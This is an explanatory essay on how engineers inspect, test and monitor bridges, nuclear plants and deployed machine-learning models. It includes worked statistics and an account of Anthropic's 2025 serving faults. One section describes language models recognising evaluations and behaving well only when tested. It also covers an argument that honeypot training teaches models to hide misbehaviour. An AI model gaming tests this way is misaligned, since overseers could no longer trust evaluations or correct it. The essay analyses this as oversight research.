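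The default intervals are now 24 months for routine bridge inspections and for inspections of steel tension members that have no backup, and 60 months for underwater inspections, according to a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers bulletin (USACE, 2026). A federal rule (Federal Register, 2022) allows up to 48 months between routine inspections for bridges that meet specific criteria, and also provides for risk-based intervals. The pump formula supports varying the interval, since equipment that fails less often needs less frequent tests. But no interval would be short enough to catch a flaw like the one in the Silver Bridge. Such a flaw calls for a different inspection method or a design with another load path.

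### How much inspectors find

The United States had required regular bridge inspections for almost 30 years before anyone comprehensively studied how reliable they were. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) tested 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies on seven bridges. The inspectors had ten tasks: six routine inspections, two in-depth inspections, and two that followed their own state's procedures.

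In a routine inspection, each inspector rated the deck, the superstructure and the foundations and supports on a scale from 0 to 9. On average, the group gave between four and five different ratings to the same element. FHWA estimated that 68% of ratings fall within one point of the average and 95% within two, so an element with an average rating of 5 could easily get anything from 3 to 7. Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, rating good elements too low and poor ones too high. Rating poor elements too high is more dangerous because it can delay repairs.

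The in-depth inspections were meant to find smaller defects, but they mostly missed them. On one bridge, inspectors checked welded details with small signs of cracking more than 300 times and correctly identified the signs 12 times. All 12 identifications came from 7 of the 44 inspectors. About 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. On another bridge, only 3 of 42 inspectors found a crack indication that the researchers had planted.

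If each inspection has a 4% chance of finding such a crack, three independent inspections will all miss it 88% of the time. The chance of missing it may be higher if the same person does all three, because inspectors who found few defects on one bridge tended to find few on others.

Combining the results of many inspectors can help. In another task, 22 teams searched a concrete deck for delamination, where layers of concrete have separated, mostly by dragging a chain over the surface and listening for a change in sound. About 19% of the deck was delaminated, but only five teams came within five percentage points of that figure. The areas marked by at least one team covered 69% of the deck, while those marked by five or more covered 21% and matched the true locations fairly well, though no owner can afford to send 22 teams to every bridge.

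These results are a poor guide to the exact error rate today. Inspectors in the deck survey could not mark the surface and had to record positions on unlined paper, which may have made them less accurate. The US government has since changed its training requirements, in 2004 and 2022. The cracks were also small, and some would become easier to find as they grew. Even so, the study is strong evidence that a clean inspection report does not prove a bridge has no cracks.

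### Davis-Besse

Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio saw signs of damage for years but failed to find the cause, so looking more closely would not have been enough. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it leaks. In March 2002, during repairs to a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel, the nozzle tipped sideways. Staff examined the area and found that acid had eaten through the full 168 mm of carbon steel, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The cooling water was held in only by a stainless steel lining about 9.5 mm thick, which was designed to resist corrosion, not to withstand the pressure.

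Boric acid had been collecting on the air coolers inside the containment. Staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001, and an engineer started planning the next cleaning as soon as each one was finished. The radiation monitors for detecting leaks went out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, often because their filters had clogged. The owner kept the plant running without stopping the leak by moving the points where the monitors sampled the air, installing extra air filters, and obtaining a looser rule in 1999 on how many leak detectors had to be working.

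The measured leakage from unidentified sources also rose about tenfold in late 1998. Staff suspected the pressure relief valves, where a temporary modification had allowed leakage into the containment, and this was probably part of the cause. But after they corrected it in 1999, leakage was still three to five times its earlier average. The total remained below the legal limit of one US gallon (3.8 litres) per minute, so the plant was not required to shut down. Tests had indicated that boric acid could corrode about 100 mm of steel a year at leak rates too small for the plant's detectors to measure directly, so the upward trend was a better warning than the limit.

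Video inspections of the lid showed a light dusting of boric acid in most places in 1996, and larger, redder deposits in 1998 and 2000. The red colour suggested rust. Staff attributed the deposits to old leaks from the flanges above, although they had found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998. In 2000, some of those inspecting the lid were astonished by what they called "mountains" of boric acid, yet the plant restarted with deposits still covering the centre of the lid. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reproduces a picture of the rust and acid that the NRC's resident inspector saw that year.

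In 2001 the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse wait until February 2002. The plant's operating company later agreed to pay $28 million to defer criminal prosecution. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the company admitted that the government could prove company employees had knowingly made false statements to get the delay.

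The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The hole was hidden under the deposits, but the leak had many evident effects. Staff treated these effects as separate maintenance problems, and handling them efficiently reduced the attention the leak received.

### Retesting a deployed model

A hospital can test an X-ray classifier periodically, as a plant operator tests a pump, by giving it images with known diagnoses. The hospital can re-run a fixed set of stored images, or mix test images into the daily workload so that they pass through the same software as real cases.

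A deployed classifier can acquire hidden faults, for example when a supplier replaces the model or a software update resizes images incorrectly. If such a fault spoils the classifier's answers once every two years on average, the λT/2 formula gives an unavailability of about 2% with monthly tests and 0.07% with daily ones. Daily tests are practical because operators can test a copy of the system while the original keeps working. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, a single changed answer shows that something has changed.

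A fixed test set has the same weakness as a generator test without a load. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the stored images still come from the old one, so the score stays the same even if the classifier does badly on new patients. The hospital has to add recent cases to the test set or monitor the incoming images. The answer key can also go out of date. In a test on Colombian law, a model that correctly applied a new statute would lose marks until someone updated the key.

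Published tests are also prone to contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data and the model can answer them from memory. A model that can answer 70% of new questions will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% if 20% of the test questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. Known-answer probes can also leak if a provider trains later models on its customers' inputs. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. Replacing them regularly also helps, although a lower score may then mean only that the new questions are harder. Running the old and new questions side by side for a while helps to show whether this is the reason.

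A test set can also contain too few rare cases. If a condition affects 1% of patients, a random set of 500 images will include about five examples. If an update causes the classifier to miss one in five patients with this condition, it would still have a 33% chance of getting all five examples right. With 50 examples, that chance would fall to about 1 in 70,000. Adding rare cases on purpose is therefore worthwhile, provided they are counted separately so that they do not distort the overall score, but testers can only do this for conditions they already know matter.

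### Models that recognise a test

A valve has no way to detect that it is being tested, so it will behave the same way in a test as in an emergency if the physical conditions are the same. This assumption is much less secure for language models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. An invented company name, or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, can reveal that a situation is a test.

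A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the results can then be badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 real task in 100 but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. It will misbehave in only 1 test in 1,000. By the testing formula in the previous section, 300 tests without a failure would support the claim of a failure rate below 1 in 100, and this model has a 74% chance of passing them all.

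MIRI's essay argues that training can make this problem worse. Developers use honeypots, which are simulated situations that give a model an incentive to deceive its trainers or break rules. If the model does so, the failure is evident. If developers then train the model until it passes, they reward it both for behaving honestly and for getting better at deceiving them. The essay concludes that such training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. The extra air filters at Davis-Besse had a similar effect, since they kept acid away from the monitors while the leak continued.

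This argument is about incentives, and it doesn't show how often training hides a fault instead of removing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of honeypots before training and in none afterwards. Training could have removed the fault or only taught the model to recognise honeypots, and the test result would be the same. If training removed four fifths of the misbehaviour and hid the rest, the true rate would fall from 10% to 2%, so the model would be safer even though the honeypots could no longer detect the remaining misbehaviour. Refusing to train against the honeypots would keep the test informative, but the model would misbehave five times as often.

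Developers can try to avoid this choice by training on some tests and reserving others, built differently, for measurement. If misbehaviour disappears in the first group but persists in the second, the training has probably taught the model to pass particular tests. The second group loses its value if developers keep retraining until the model passes it, and a model that recognises both kinds of test will pass both. Tests based on records of real tasks should be harder to recognise. Developers can also check samples of the model's actual work, where there is no test to recognise, but they will find some failures only after the harm is done.

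## Continuous measurement in service

Tests and inspections show the condition of a system on particular days. Between inspections and tests, an owner can monitor the system continuously in ordinary use, with sensors on a bridge, failure records at a reactor or logs of a model's answers. Ordinary conditions vary a lot and damage is rare, so the hard part is deciding which changes matter.

### Vibration and stiffness

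Structural health monitoring uses permanently installed sensors to look for damage in a structure. Engineers treat it as a statistical problem. They measure quantities such as acceleration or strain (how much the material stretches), reduce the recordings to a few numbers called features, and model how those features vary while the structure is healthy. They flag readings that do not fit the model.

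A common feature is the natural frequency, the rate at which a structure vibrates once something has set it moving. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, it is

f = (1/2π) √(k/m).

Cracks make a bridge less stiff, so its natural frequencies fall. Frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so a 10% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by only about 5%. A real bridge has many natural frequencies, and damage in one place affects some of them more than others.

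### The Z24 bridge

Z24 was a concrete bridge over the A1 motorway between Bern and Zürich. Engineers monitored it for almost a year before its demolition. In the last month they deliberately damaged it in stages, finally rupturing steel tendons. *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* (2002) describes how a team measured the bridge's vibrations on the night after each stage. The sensors recorded acceleration 100 times a second for about 11 minutes at a time. In the tests without a mechanical shaker, most of the movement came from the air pressure waves of traffic passing underneath.

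Researchers know when the damage began, so Z24 offers a rare chance to check whether a detection method works. The bridge's natural frequencies also changed with air temperature, which ranged from −9°C to 36°C during the year. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022), a later study of the Z24 data, puts the effect of temperature on these frequencies at about 30% and the effect of the damage at about 7%. By the formula above, a 7% fall in frequency corresponds to a loss of about 14% in stiffness, but the weather can easily hide a fall of that size.

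According to *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge*, temperature changes the stiffness of the bridge's materials, and frozen soil can hold its supports more firmly. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) attributes the highest frequencies to extreme cold stiffening the deck. Since cold raises the frequencies and damage lowers them, a damaged bridge in a hard frost can have higher frequencies than a healthy one in summer.

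Peeters and De Roeck (2001) modelled each frequency as a function of temperature, using only data from the healthy bridge, and then compared new readings with the model. If a frequency fell outside the model's confidence interval, something other than temperature had probably changed it.

Suppose a healthy bridge has a frequency, in hertz, of

f = 4.10 − 0.008T,

where T is the temperature in °C, and readings scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.02. A reading of 3.86 at 30°C is exactly as expected. A reading of 3.95 at 5°C is higher, but the model predicts 4.06, so it is 5.5 standard deviations too low and engineers should investigate. A fixed alarm limit of 3.90 would get both cases wrong.

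A straight line like this may fit poorly below freezing even if it fits well at higher temperatures. If engineers fitted it to summer data alone, the first frost could set off a false alarm or hide real damage.

Engineers can also remove the effect of the weather without measuring the weather itself. *On topological data analysis for structural dynamics* (2022) treats the first four frequencies of the Z24 bridge as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which such points vary most while the bridge is healthy. If the weather causes most of this variation, engineers can ignore those directions and look for changes in the others. But some kinds of damage may shift the frequencies in the same direction as a warm day does, and the method would then remove the evidence of that damage too.

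Z24 is an easier test than most bridges would be. Engineers damaged it on purpose, on known dates, all at the end of the year. A sensor that drifted slowly over the same year could therefore look like a successful damage detector. *System-reliability based multi-ensemble of GAN and one-class joint Gaussian distributions* (2021) also removed faulty sensor channels by hand and kept 18, because the aim was to detect structural damage, not instrument failures. The owner of a working bridge has to distinguish damage from sensor faults while the data are coming in.

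### Listening for broken wires

Natural frequencies are a poor guide to some kinds of damage. In September 2024 part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe after corrosion had cracked its prestressing steel, which is held under high tension to compress the concrete. If some of the steel wires break but the rest keep the concrete compressed, the bridge may lose very little stiffness, so its frequencies hardly change.

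Acoustic monitoring detects the sound of each wire as it snaps. If two sensors are 10 metres apart and sound travels through the concrete at 4,000 metres per second, a difference of one millisecond between their signals means the break is 4 metres closer to one than to the other. A break on the line between them is therefore 3 metres from the sensor the sound reaches first and 7 from the other.

This method misses any wires that broke before the sensors were in place. Suppose a section has 100 wires and needs at least 60 intact. If 30 were already broken when monitoring began, the section reaches its limit after the sensors record only ten breaks. Engineers therefore need a separate estimate of the steel's condition at the start, for instance from opening the concrete in a few places.

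### Why most alarms are false

Imagine 1,000 bridges, each with a monitor that checks for damage once a day. It raises a false alarm on 1% of the days when the bridge is healthy and detects damage on 95% of the days when the bridge is damaged. Damage is present on 1 bridge-day in 10,000. On an average day,

real alarms = 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.095

false alarms = 1,000 × 0.9999 × 0.01 = 10.0.

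In a year, the owner would receive about 3,650 false alarms and 35 real ones. Only about 1% of the alarms would be real, so staff might well start to ignore them all.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more damage. If the readings are normally distributed, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the expected value. A detection rate of 95% then means damage lowers the readings by 3.97 standard deviations on average. Moving the threshold to 3.72 standard deviations cuts false alarms across all 1,000 bridges to one every ten days. About 38% of alarms are now real, but the detection rate drops to 60%.

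Damage persists, so it may be better to wait for a series of alarms on three consecutive days. If the readings on different days are independent, a false series will start on only one healthy bridge-day in a million, and the system will still detect damage 86% of the time. But bad weather can also last for days, so the readings may not be independent. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another the next day, there will be 2.5 false series a day, and only about 3% of all series will be real. A cold spell that the model handles badly can also set off alarms on many bridges at once.

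The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how people respond to each one. Ten a day are manageable if an engineer spends five minutes looking at a chart for each, but not if the owner closes the road every time.

### The US maintenance rule

Nuclear plant owners can monitor much of their equipment more simply, by recording how often it fails and how long it is out of service. According to *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* (Lochbaum, 2016), the NRC noticed in the mid-1980s that poor maintenance was causing more safety problems. Some machines that had been running well broke down soon after routine maintenance. In 1991 the NRC published the maintenance rule, which took effect in 1996. It required owners to check whether their existing maintenance methods worked, but did not prescribe new ones.

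NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) quotes the rule, which requires owners to set goals for the performance or condition of their equipment and take corrective action if it does not meet them. Equipment is exempt if preventive maintenance demonstrably keeps it in working order. Under the industry's standard procedure, most equipment starts in this exempt group, where it must meet performance criteria such as a maximum number of failures. If it does not meet them, or repeatedly fails in ways that maintenance could have prevented, the owner must set goals for it and monitor it more closely.

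Suppose the limit for an emergency generator is one failure in 50 starts. A good generator that fails on 1% of starts will exceed this limit by chance about 9% of the time, while a poor one that fails on 5% will exceed it 72% of the time. The limit will therefore trigger goals for some sound equipment and miss some poor equipment. A limit of zero failures would catch more poor generators, but 39% of the good ones would exceed it.

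In *Lessons Learned from Early Implementation of The Maintenance Rule*, Petrone, Correia and Black describe visits between September 1994 and March 1995 to nine plants that volunteered to try the rule early. Some owners were reluctant to move equipment out of the exempt group because they thought it would make their maintenance look ineffective. The NRC team assured them that moving equipment would not count against them. It also warned managers not to treat the number of items outside the exempt group as a measure of performance, because staff might then avoid reporting that equipment had missed its criteria.

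One plant left its circulating water system out of the programme partly because the system had never failed in a way that shut down the reactor. The team disagreed because the rule covers equipment whose failure *could* cause a shutdown. By the testing formula in an earlier section, a clean record is also weak evidence unless it covers many demands.

The team also found that owners were monitoring some redundant equipment only as a group. At one plant, either of two pumps could supply fuel to the emergency generators. Routine tests showed only whether enough fuel arrived, so one pump could deteriorate unnoticed while the other worked. If the good pump fails on 1% of tests and the bad one on 50%, and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.5% of tests. The pair would then have a better record than a single good pump, although the plant had lost much of its backup.

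Monitoring of buildings and other structures was weaker still. Most of the plants gave it a low priority, and many considered their structures inherently reliable. One owner's criterion was that a structure must not deteriorate enough to disable the equipment inside. A leaking roof would have met this criterion until the water caused a failure, so the team suggested "no water leaks" instead. The team also objected to criteria that only counted failures, because they give no early warning.

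Detecting a fault also does little good if the repair does not address its cause. At one plant, a steam-driven emergency pump shut itself down because it was running too fast. Staff blamed a faulty circuit card and replaced it. Three months later it happened twice more, and they blamed another card and then a seal. Two months after that it happened a fourth time, and they blamed the card again. The team thought that investigating the first failure more thoroughly might have prevented the rest.

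### Reliability and time out of service

Maintenance can prevent failures, but equipment is often unavailable while staff work on it. The rule therefore requires owners to balance preventing failures against keeping equipment available. Suppose a pump has a 2% chance of failing when needed. Forty hours of maintenance a year would lower this to 1.2% but make the pump unavailable 0.46% of the time, so the total chance that it cannot do its job would fall from 2% to about 1.7%. If another 40 hours lowered the chance of failure only to 1.0%, the total would rise to 1.9% because the pump would be unavailable for twice as long.

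Petrone and colleagues found the nine plants' plans for this balance reasonable, but no plant had fully implemented them, so the team could not judge whether they worked. Some owners planned to use their PRA to set limits. Several were drawing up tables of equipment that must not be out of service at the same time. One plant allowed no work in its electrical switchyard while an emergency generator was under maintenance, because a mistake there could cut off outside power while the backup was unavailable.

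By July 1998 the NRC had inspected every US plant under the rule. It found that some owners had taken equipment out of service without first assessing the effect on safety, in some cases significantly increasing the risk. In 1999 it amended the rule to require owners to assess and manage the risk before any maintenance.

Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, called the rule the best thing the NRC had done in his nearly 40 years in the industry. His praise carries some weight because he often criticized the agency, but he gave no figures showing that failures fell afterwards. The rule had been in force for more than five years when workers at Davis-Besse found the hole in the reactor lid. Staff there had plenty of data on clogged filters and dirty air coolers but did not connect the two problems.

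### Checking one prediction at a time

Developers of learned systems, which have no natural frequency to monitor, can compare new inputs with known ones. Saria and Subbaswamy describe an approach called pointwise reliability, which decides for each input whether to trust the model's answer. An answer is more trustworthy if the input is close to examples in the training data (the density principle) and if the model was accurate on the examples closest to the input (the local fit principle).

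Suppose a hospital compares each new X-ray with the 50 most similar images in a reference set. An image from an unfamiliar scanner may have no close neighbours and fail the density check. Another may have 50 close neighbours but fail the local fit check because the model diagnosed only 32 of them correctly. A radiologist can then read both images without relying on the model. The reference images should be ones the developers held back from training, because a large network can memorise its training images and appear accurate on nearly all of them.

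Both checks depend on a good measure of similarity, and the problems with certified robustness show that the distance between pixels is a poor one. An answer that is right for the wrong reason can also pass them. A pneumonia network that identifies the hospital from a metal token could be accurate on similar images from the same hospital, so its answers would pass the local fit check. Saria and Subbaswamy also recommend human checks, which can reveal cases where a model is confident but wrong.

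### Drift and missing labels

Checking inputs one at a time can miss a gradual change across all of them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on how developers watch for such changes. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as an older group of patients. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, as when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease. The review uses "label drift" for a change in the mix of the model's answers.

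Accuracy would be the most useful thing to monitor, but measuring it requires labels, the correct answers for new cases, which often arrive late or not at all. A hospital may learn only weeks later whether a patient had pneumonia, and if doctors follow up only the patients the model flags, the hospital will never learn about many of the cases the model missed. According to Naveed and colleagues, operators therefore use data drift and label drift as substitutes for measuring accuracy.

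To test for data drift, an operator can compare a feature, such as image brightness, in old and new images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. If the median brightness of the old images is 0.5 and only 30% of the new ones are below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.2. With n images in each group, the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is

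1.36 × √(2/n).

The threshold is 0.19 for 100 images and 0.006 for 100,000. A busy system will therefore raise alarms for differences too small to affect its accuracy. Monitoring many features also adds false alarms, since 200 daily tests with a 1% false-alarm rate produce two a day on average.

Tests on outputs are simpler but can miss serious failures. Suppose 80 of a hospital's 1,000 weekly patients have pneumonia. The classifier flags 72 of them and 28 healthy patients, or 100 in all. After a scanner change, it flags 48 of the patients with pneumonia and 52 healthy ones. Missed cases have risen from 8 to 32, but a test on the number of flags detects nothing because the total is still 100. The test can also give a false alarm in flu season, when the number of flags rises because more patients are ill, even though the classifier is working normally.

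Bridge engineers also usually lack labels, because they rarely know for certain whether a bridge is damaged. But they know from physics that a loss of stiffness lowers the natural frequencies, other things being equal. No comparable rule connects data drift with accuracy. A model can be unaffected by a large change in its inputs, yet fail badly after a small change in a feature it relies on heavily.

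To remedy this, radiologists can label a random 100 of the 1,000 images each week, whatever the classifier's answer. About eight will show pneumonia. The classifier would miss an average of 0.8 of these a week before the scanner change and 3.2 afterwards. One bad week could be chance, but over four weeks the expected totals are 3.2 and 12.8, which are easier to tell apart. The hospital could find the problem in about a month, plus the time to confirm each diagnosis, and then decide whether to retrain the classifier.

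### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some answers from Claude, the company's family of language models, worse than usual in August and early September 2025. All three were in the software and servers that ran the models, and none came from new training or a change in users' requests.

| Fault | Introduced | Effect | Main correction |
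|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Fixed on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| Faulty choice of the next word | 25 or 26 August | Likely words sometimes dropped out | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

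The first fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work between servers made the fault much worse, and in the peak hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got several poor answers in a row. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

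The second fault came from a configuration error on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault affected how Claude chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). Claude calculates a probability for each possible token, then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations that used different levels of numerical precision and so gave different results for which token was most probable. In August they corrected this and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a faster, approximate method of finding the top tokens, which sometimes gave completely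 wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, and engineers fixed the first fault 30 days after it appeared. The company had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It says these checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints rose on 29 August, staff did not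 immediately connect the rise with that day's change to the servers.

The first fault was hard to detect with a benchmark. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is too large to detect that fall. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the fall would take about 250,000 questions. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which is large enough to notice, but only if the test questions go through the same routing as real requests.

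Users had a better chance of noticing. If each message independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, about a third of the people who send 50 messages will have at least one misrouted. They may also remember an oddly bad answer that a benchmark would average away.

This is the company's own account, and it gives no measurement of how much worse the answers became. The company's earlier status notice, quoted in Willison (2025), said that the Sonnet 4 fault affected "a small percentage" of requests. That was true for most of August, but it gave little idea of how high the percentage rose in the worst hour or how many programmers were affected.

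Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably. It also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and to build better tools for investigating complaints. Its engineers had already added tests for unexpected characters, which should catch a repeat of the second fault. Tests for data drift would probably have missed all three faults, because the requests had not changed.

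The average over all servers had hidden a bad group, much as the good fuel pump could hide the bad one. Anthropic could monitor each combination of model, chip and platform separately, but this would produce more false alarms. Five models, three types of chip and three platforms make up to 45 combinations. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, there would be one about every two days, which is manageable if an engineer can quickly rerun the test with more questions.

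## Reassessing a system as it ages and its surroundings change

Engineers reassess a bridge or a reactor because it may have weakened since construction, or because its surroundings may no longer match what the designers assumed. Inspection mainly helps with weakening. Checking a bridge pier for cracks, for example, does not show whether the ships that pass it are now larger than the designers assumed.

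### Brittle steel in reactor vessels

The steel vessel around a reactor core has no backup and is very hard to replace, so its condition can determine how long a plant runs. Neutrons from the core knock atoms in the steel out of place. This damage raises the steel's transition temperature, below which it is brittle and tends to crack instead of stretching. The main danger is an accident in which emergency pumps inject cold water into a hot vessel that is still under pressure.

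Owners put capsules holding specimens of similar steel inside the vessel, usually before the reactor first starts, because they can't keep cutting test pieces out of the vessel wall. According to the NRC, US owners must do this if the most exposed part of the vessel will receive more than 10¹⁷ high-energy neutrons per square centimetre over its design life. Some reactors started with eight capsules. The owner removes one every few years and breaks its specimens in a laboratory.

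The NRC uses these tests to check the steel's present condition and to predict how it will age. Capsules often sit closer to the core than the wall does, so they age faster. If a capsule receives neutrons 1.5 times as fast as the wall, specimens removed after 40 years show the condition the wall will reach after 60.

Beyond that point, the prediction depends on a formula. Suppose the transition temperature starts at 0°C, the limit is 100°C, and specimens show a rise of 60°C at the dose the wall receives in 40 years. If the rise grows with the square root of the dose, it will be 85°C after 80 years and the vessel will pass. If it grows in proportion to the dose, it will be 120°C and the vessel will fail. Testing one more capsule with a higher dose could settle the question, but owners chose the number of capsules for the original licence period. For plants running from 60 to 80 years, NRC's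 *XI.M31 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, which describes an acceptable surveillance programme, therefore also covers the use of capsules that owners kept in reserve.

An owner can slow the damage to a reactor vessel by rearranging the fuel so that fewer neutrons reach the vessel wall. The NRC (1995) set requirements for thermal annealing, or heating the vessel until the steel regains some of its toughness.

### Licence renewal and periodic safety review

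US reactors start with a 40-year licence, which the NRC can extend by 20 years at a time. In April 2026 it approved second extensions for both reactors at St. Lucie in Florida (Nuclear News, *NRC approves St. Lucie SLRs*, 2026). Unit 1, which started in 1976, can now run until 2056, and Unit 2, which started in 1983, until 2063. In 2025 the NRC renewed 13 reactor licences, covering 12,000 megawatts in total.

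To get a licence extension, the owner must show how it will manage ageing. NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* describes a general report in which the agency's staff have evaluated ageing-management programmes. An owner whose programme matches one of these does not have to justify it from scratch. The review focuses on long-lived components with no moving parts, such as the vessel, pipes and containment. The maintenance rule covers pumps and generators instead.

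Many other countries, including France and the United Kingdom, use a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. Reviewers assess ageing, compare the plant with current standards, and re-examine hazards such as floods. For a US renewal, the NRC mainly checks whether an ageing plant will keep meeting the requirements that already apply to it, and handles new hazards through separate rules and orders.

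The periodic review is better suited to changes in the surroundings, because someone has to re-examine the old assumptions on a fixed date even if nothing has gone wrong. Its weakness is the gap between reviews. If new evidence about a flood arrives a year after one review, no one should wait nine years for the next review to consider it.

### Updating the estimate for one beam

An inspection rarely settles whether a structure has weakened, but it changes the odds. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Take the beam from the section on design margins, which has a yearly failure probability of about 6 in 100,000 when sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that corrosion has removed 20% of its strength. Its mean resistance would then be 240 instead of 300, with a standard deviation of 24, and its reliability index would be

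(240 − 150) / √(24² + 25²) = 2.60,

which corresponds to a yearly failure probability of 4.7 in 1,000. Before any inspection, the overall probability is the weighted average,

0.9 × 0.00006 + 0.1 × 0.0047 = 0.0005.

Almost 90% of this risk comes from the 10% chance of corrosion.

Now suppose an inspection detects such a loss 80% of the time and wrongly reports one in 5% of sound beams. A clean result can come from a corroded beam that the inspector misjudged (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) or from a sound beam (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855). The chance of corrosion after a clean result is therefore

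0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855) = 2.3%.

The same calculation for a reported loss gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%.

| Inspection result | Chance that the beam has lost strength | Yearly failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 5 in 10,000 |
| Clean | 2.3% | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| Loss reported | 64% | 3 in 1,000 |

Even after a clean result, the beam is nearly three times as likely to fail as one known to be sound. After a reported loss, there is still a 36% chance that the beam is not corroded, so a second inspection by a different method may be worthwhile before expensive repairs. If the second inspection is equally accurate, its errors are independent of the first's, and it finds no loss, the chance of corrosion falls from 64% to 27%.

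A poor inspection barely changes the estimated chance of damage. In the FHWA trials, inspectors correctly identified about 4% of the signs of cracking at welds. With a detection rate of 4% and the same rate of false calls, a clean result would leave the chance of damage at about 10%, where it started.

Vrouwenvelder and colleagues list proof loading, along with inspection and monitoring, as a source of evidence about existing structures. In proof loading, engineers apply a known heavy load and see whether the structure holds. If the weakened beam survives a load effect of 200, its yearly failure probability falls from 4.7 to about 1.6 in 1,000, because survival rules out the lowest strengths. But the test has a 5% chance of breaking the beam, so engineers normally add the load in steps and stop at the first sign of distress.

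### Load limits, strengthening and closure

The owner of a weak bridge can restrict traffic, strengthen the bridge or close it. In the example, where the beam has lost a fifth of its strength, reducing both the mean and the standard deviation of the load effect by a fifth would return the reliability index to its original value of 3.84.

The reduction in traffic load usually has to be larger than that, because the owner cannot restrict the weight of the bridge itself. If half the mean load effect comes from the bridge's own weight, reducing the total by 20%, from 150 to 120, means reducing the traffic part by 40%, from 75 to 45. The limit also works only if drivers obey it.

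A weight limit based on a wrong calculation may offer no protection. The NTSB reports that the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh had a posted limit of 26 tons when it collapsed in January 2022. It later asked for checks on whether owners of badly deteriorated bridges had recalculated their load ratings when they should have, and whether the assumptions behind the ratings were correct. It also wanted better guidance on measuring the thickness of the road surface, because extra layers of asphalt add weight and leave less of the bridge's strength for traffic.

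Strengthening is expensive but keeps the road fully open in the long run. Closure removes the danger to traffic at once but sends drivers onto other roads with their own risks.

### Why an old structure can have a lower target

JCSS advises that the target reliability for existing structures should usually be lower than for new ones, because existing structures cost more to improve. Making a new beam 7% stronger takes a little more steel, while doing the same to a beam in service can require scaffolding, temporary supports and months of lane closures for the same reduction in risk.

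For moderate consequences of failure, JCSS's table sets a target index of 4.2 when safety measures have a normal cost and 3.3 when they are expensive. The lower target raises the acceptable yearly failure probability from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 10,000. Against this lower target, the example beam is borderline before inspection, acceptable after a clean result and unacceptable after a reported loss. A shorter remaining life can also justify a lower target, since the owner would get fewer years of benefit from money spent on safety.

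This argument is about cost. An old beam's failure is as dangerous to the people below as a new one's, so Köhler's requirement to keep spending while it saves lives at an acceptable price still applies. The lower target is also hard to defend if an owner delays cheap repairs until only expensive ones remain.

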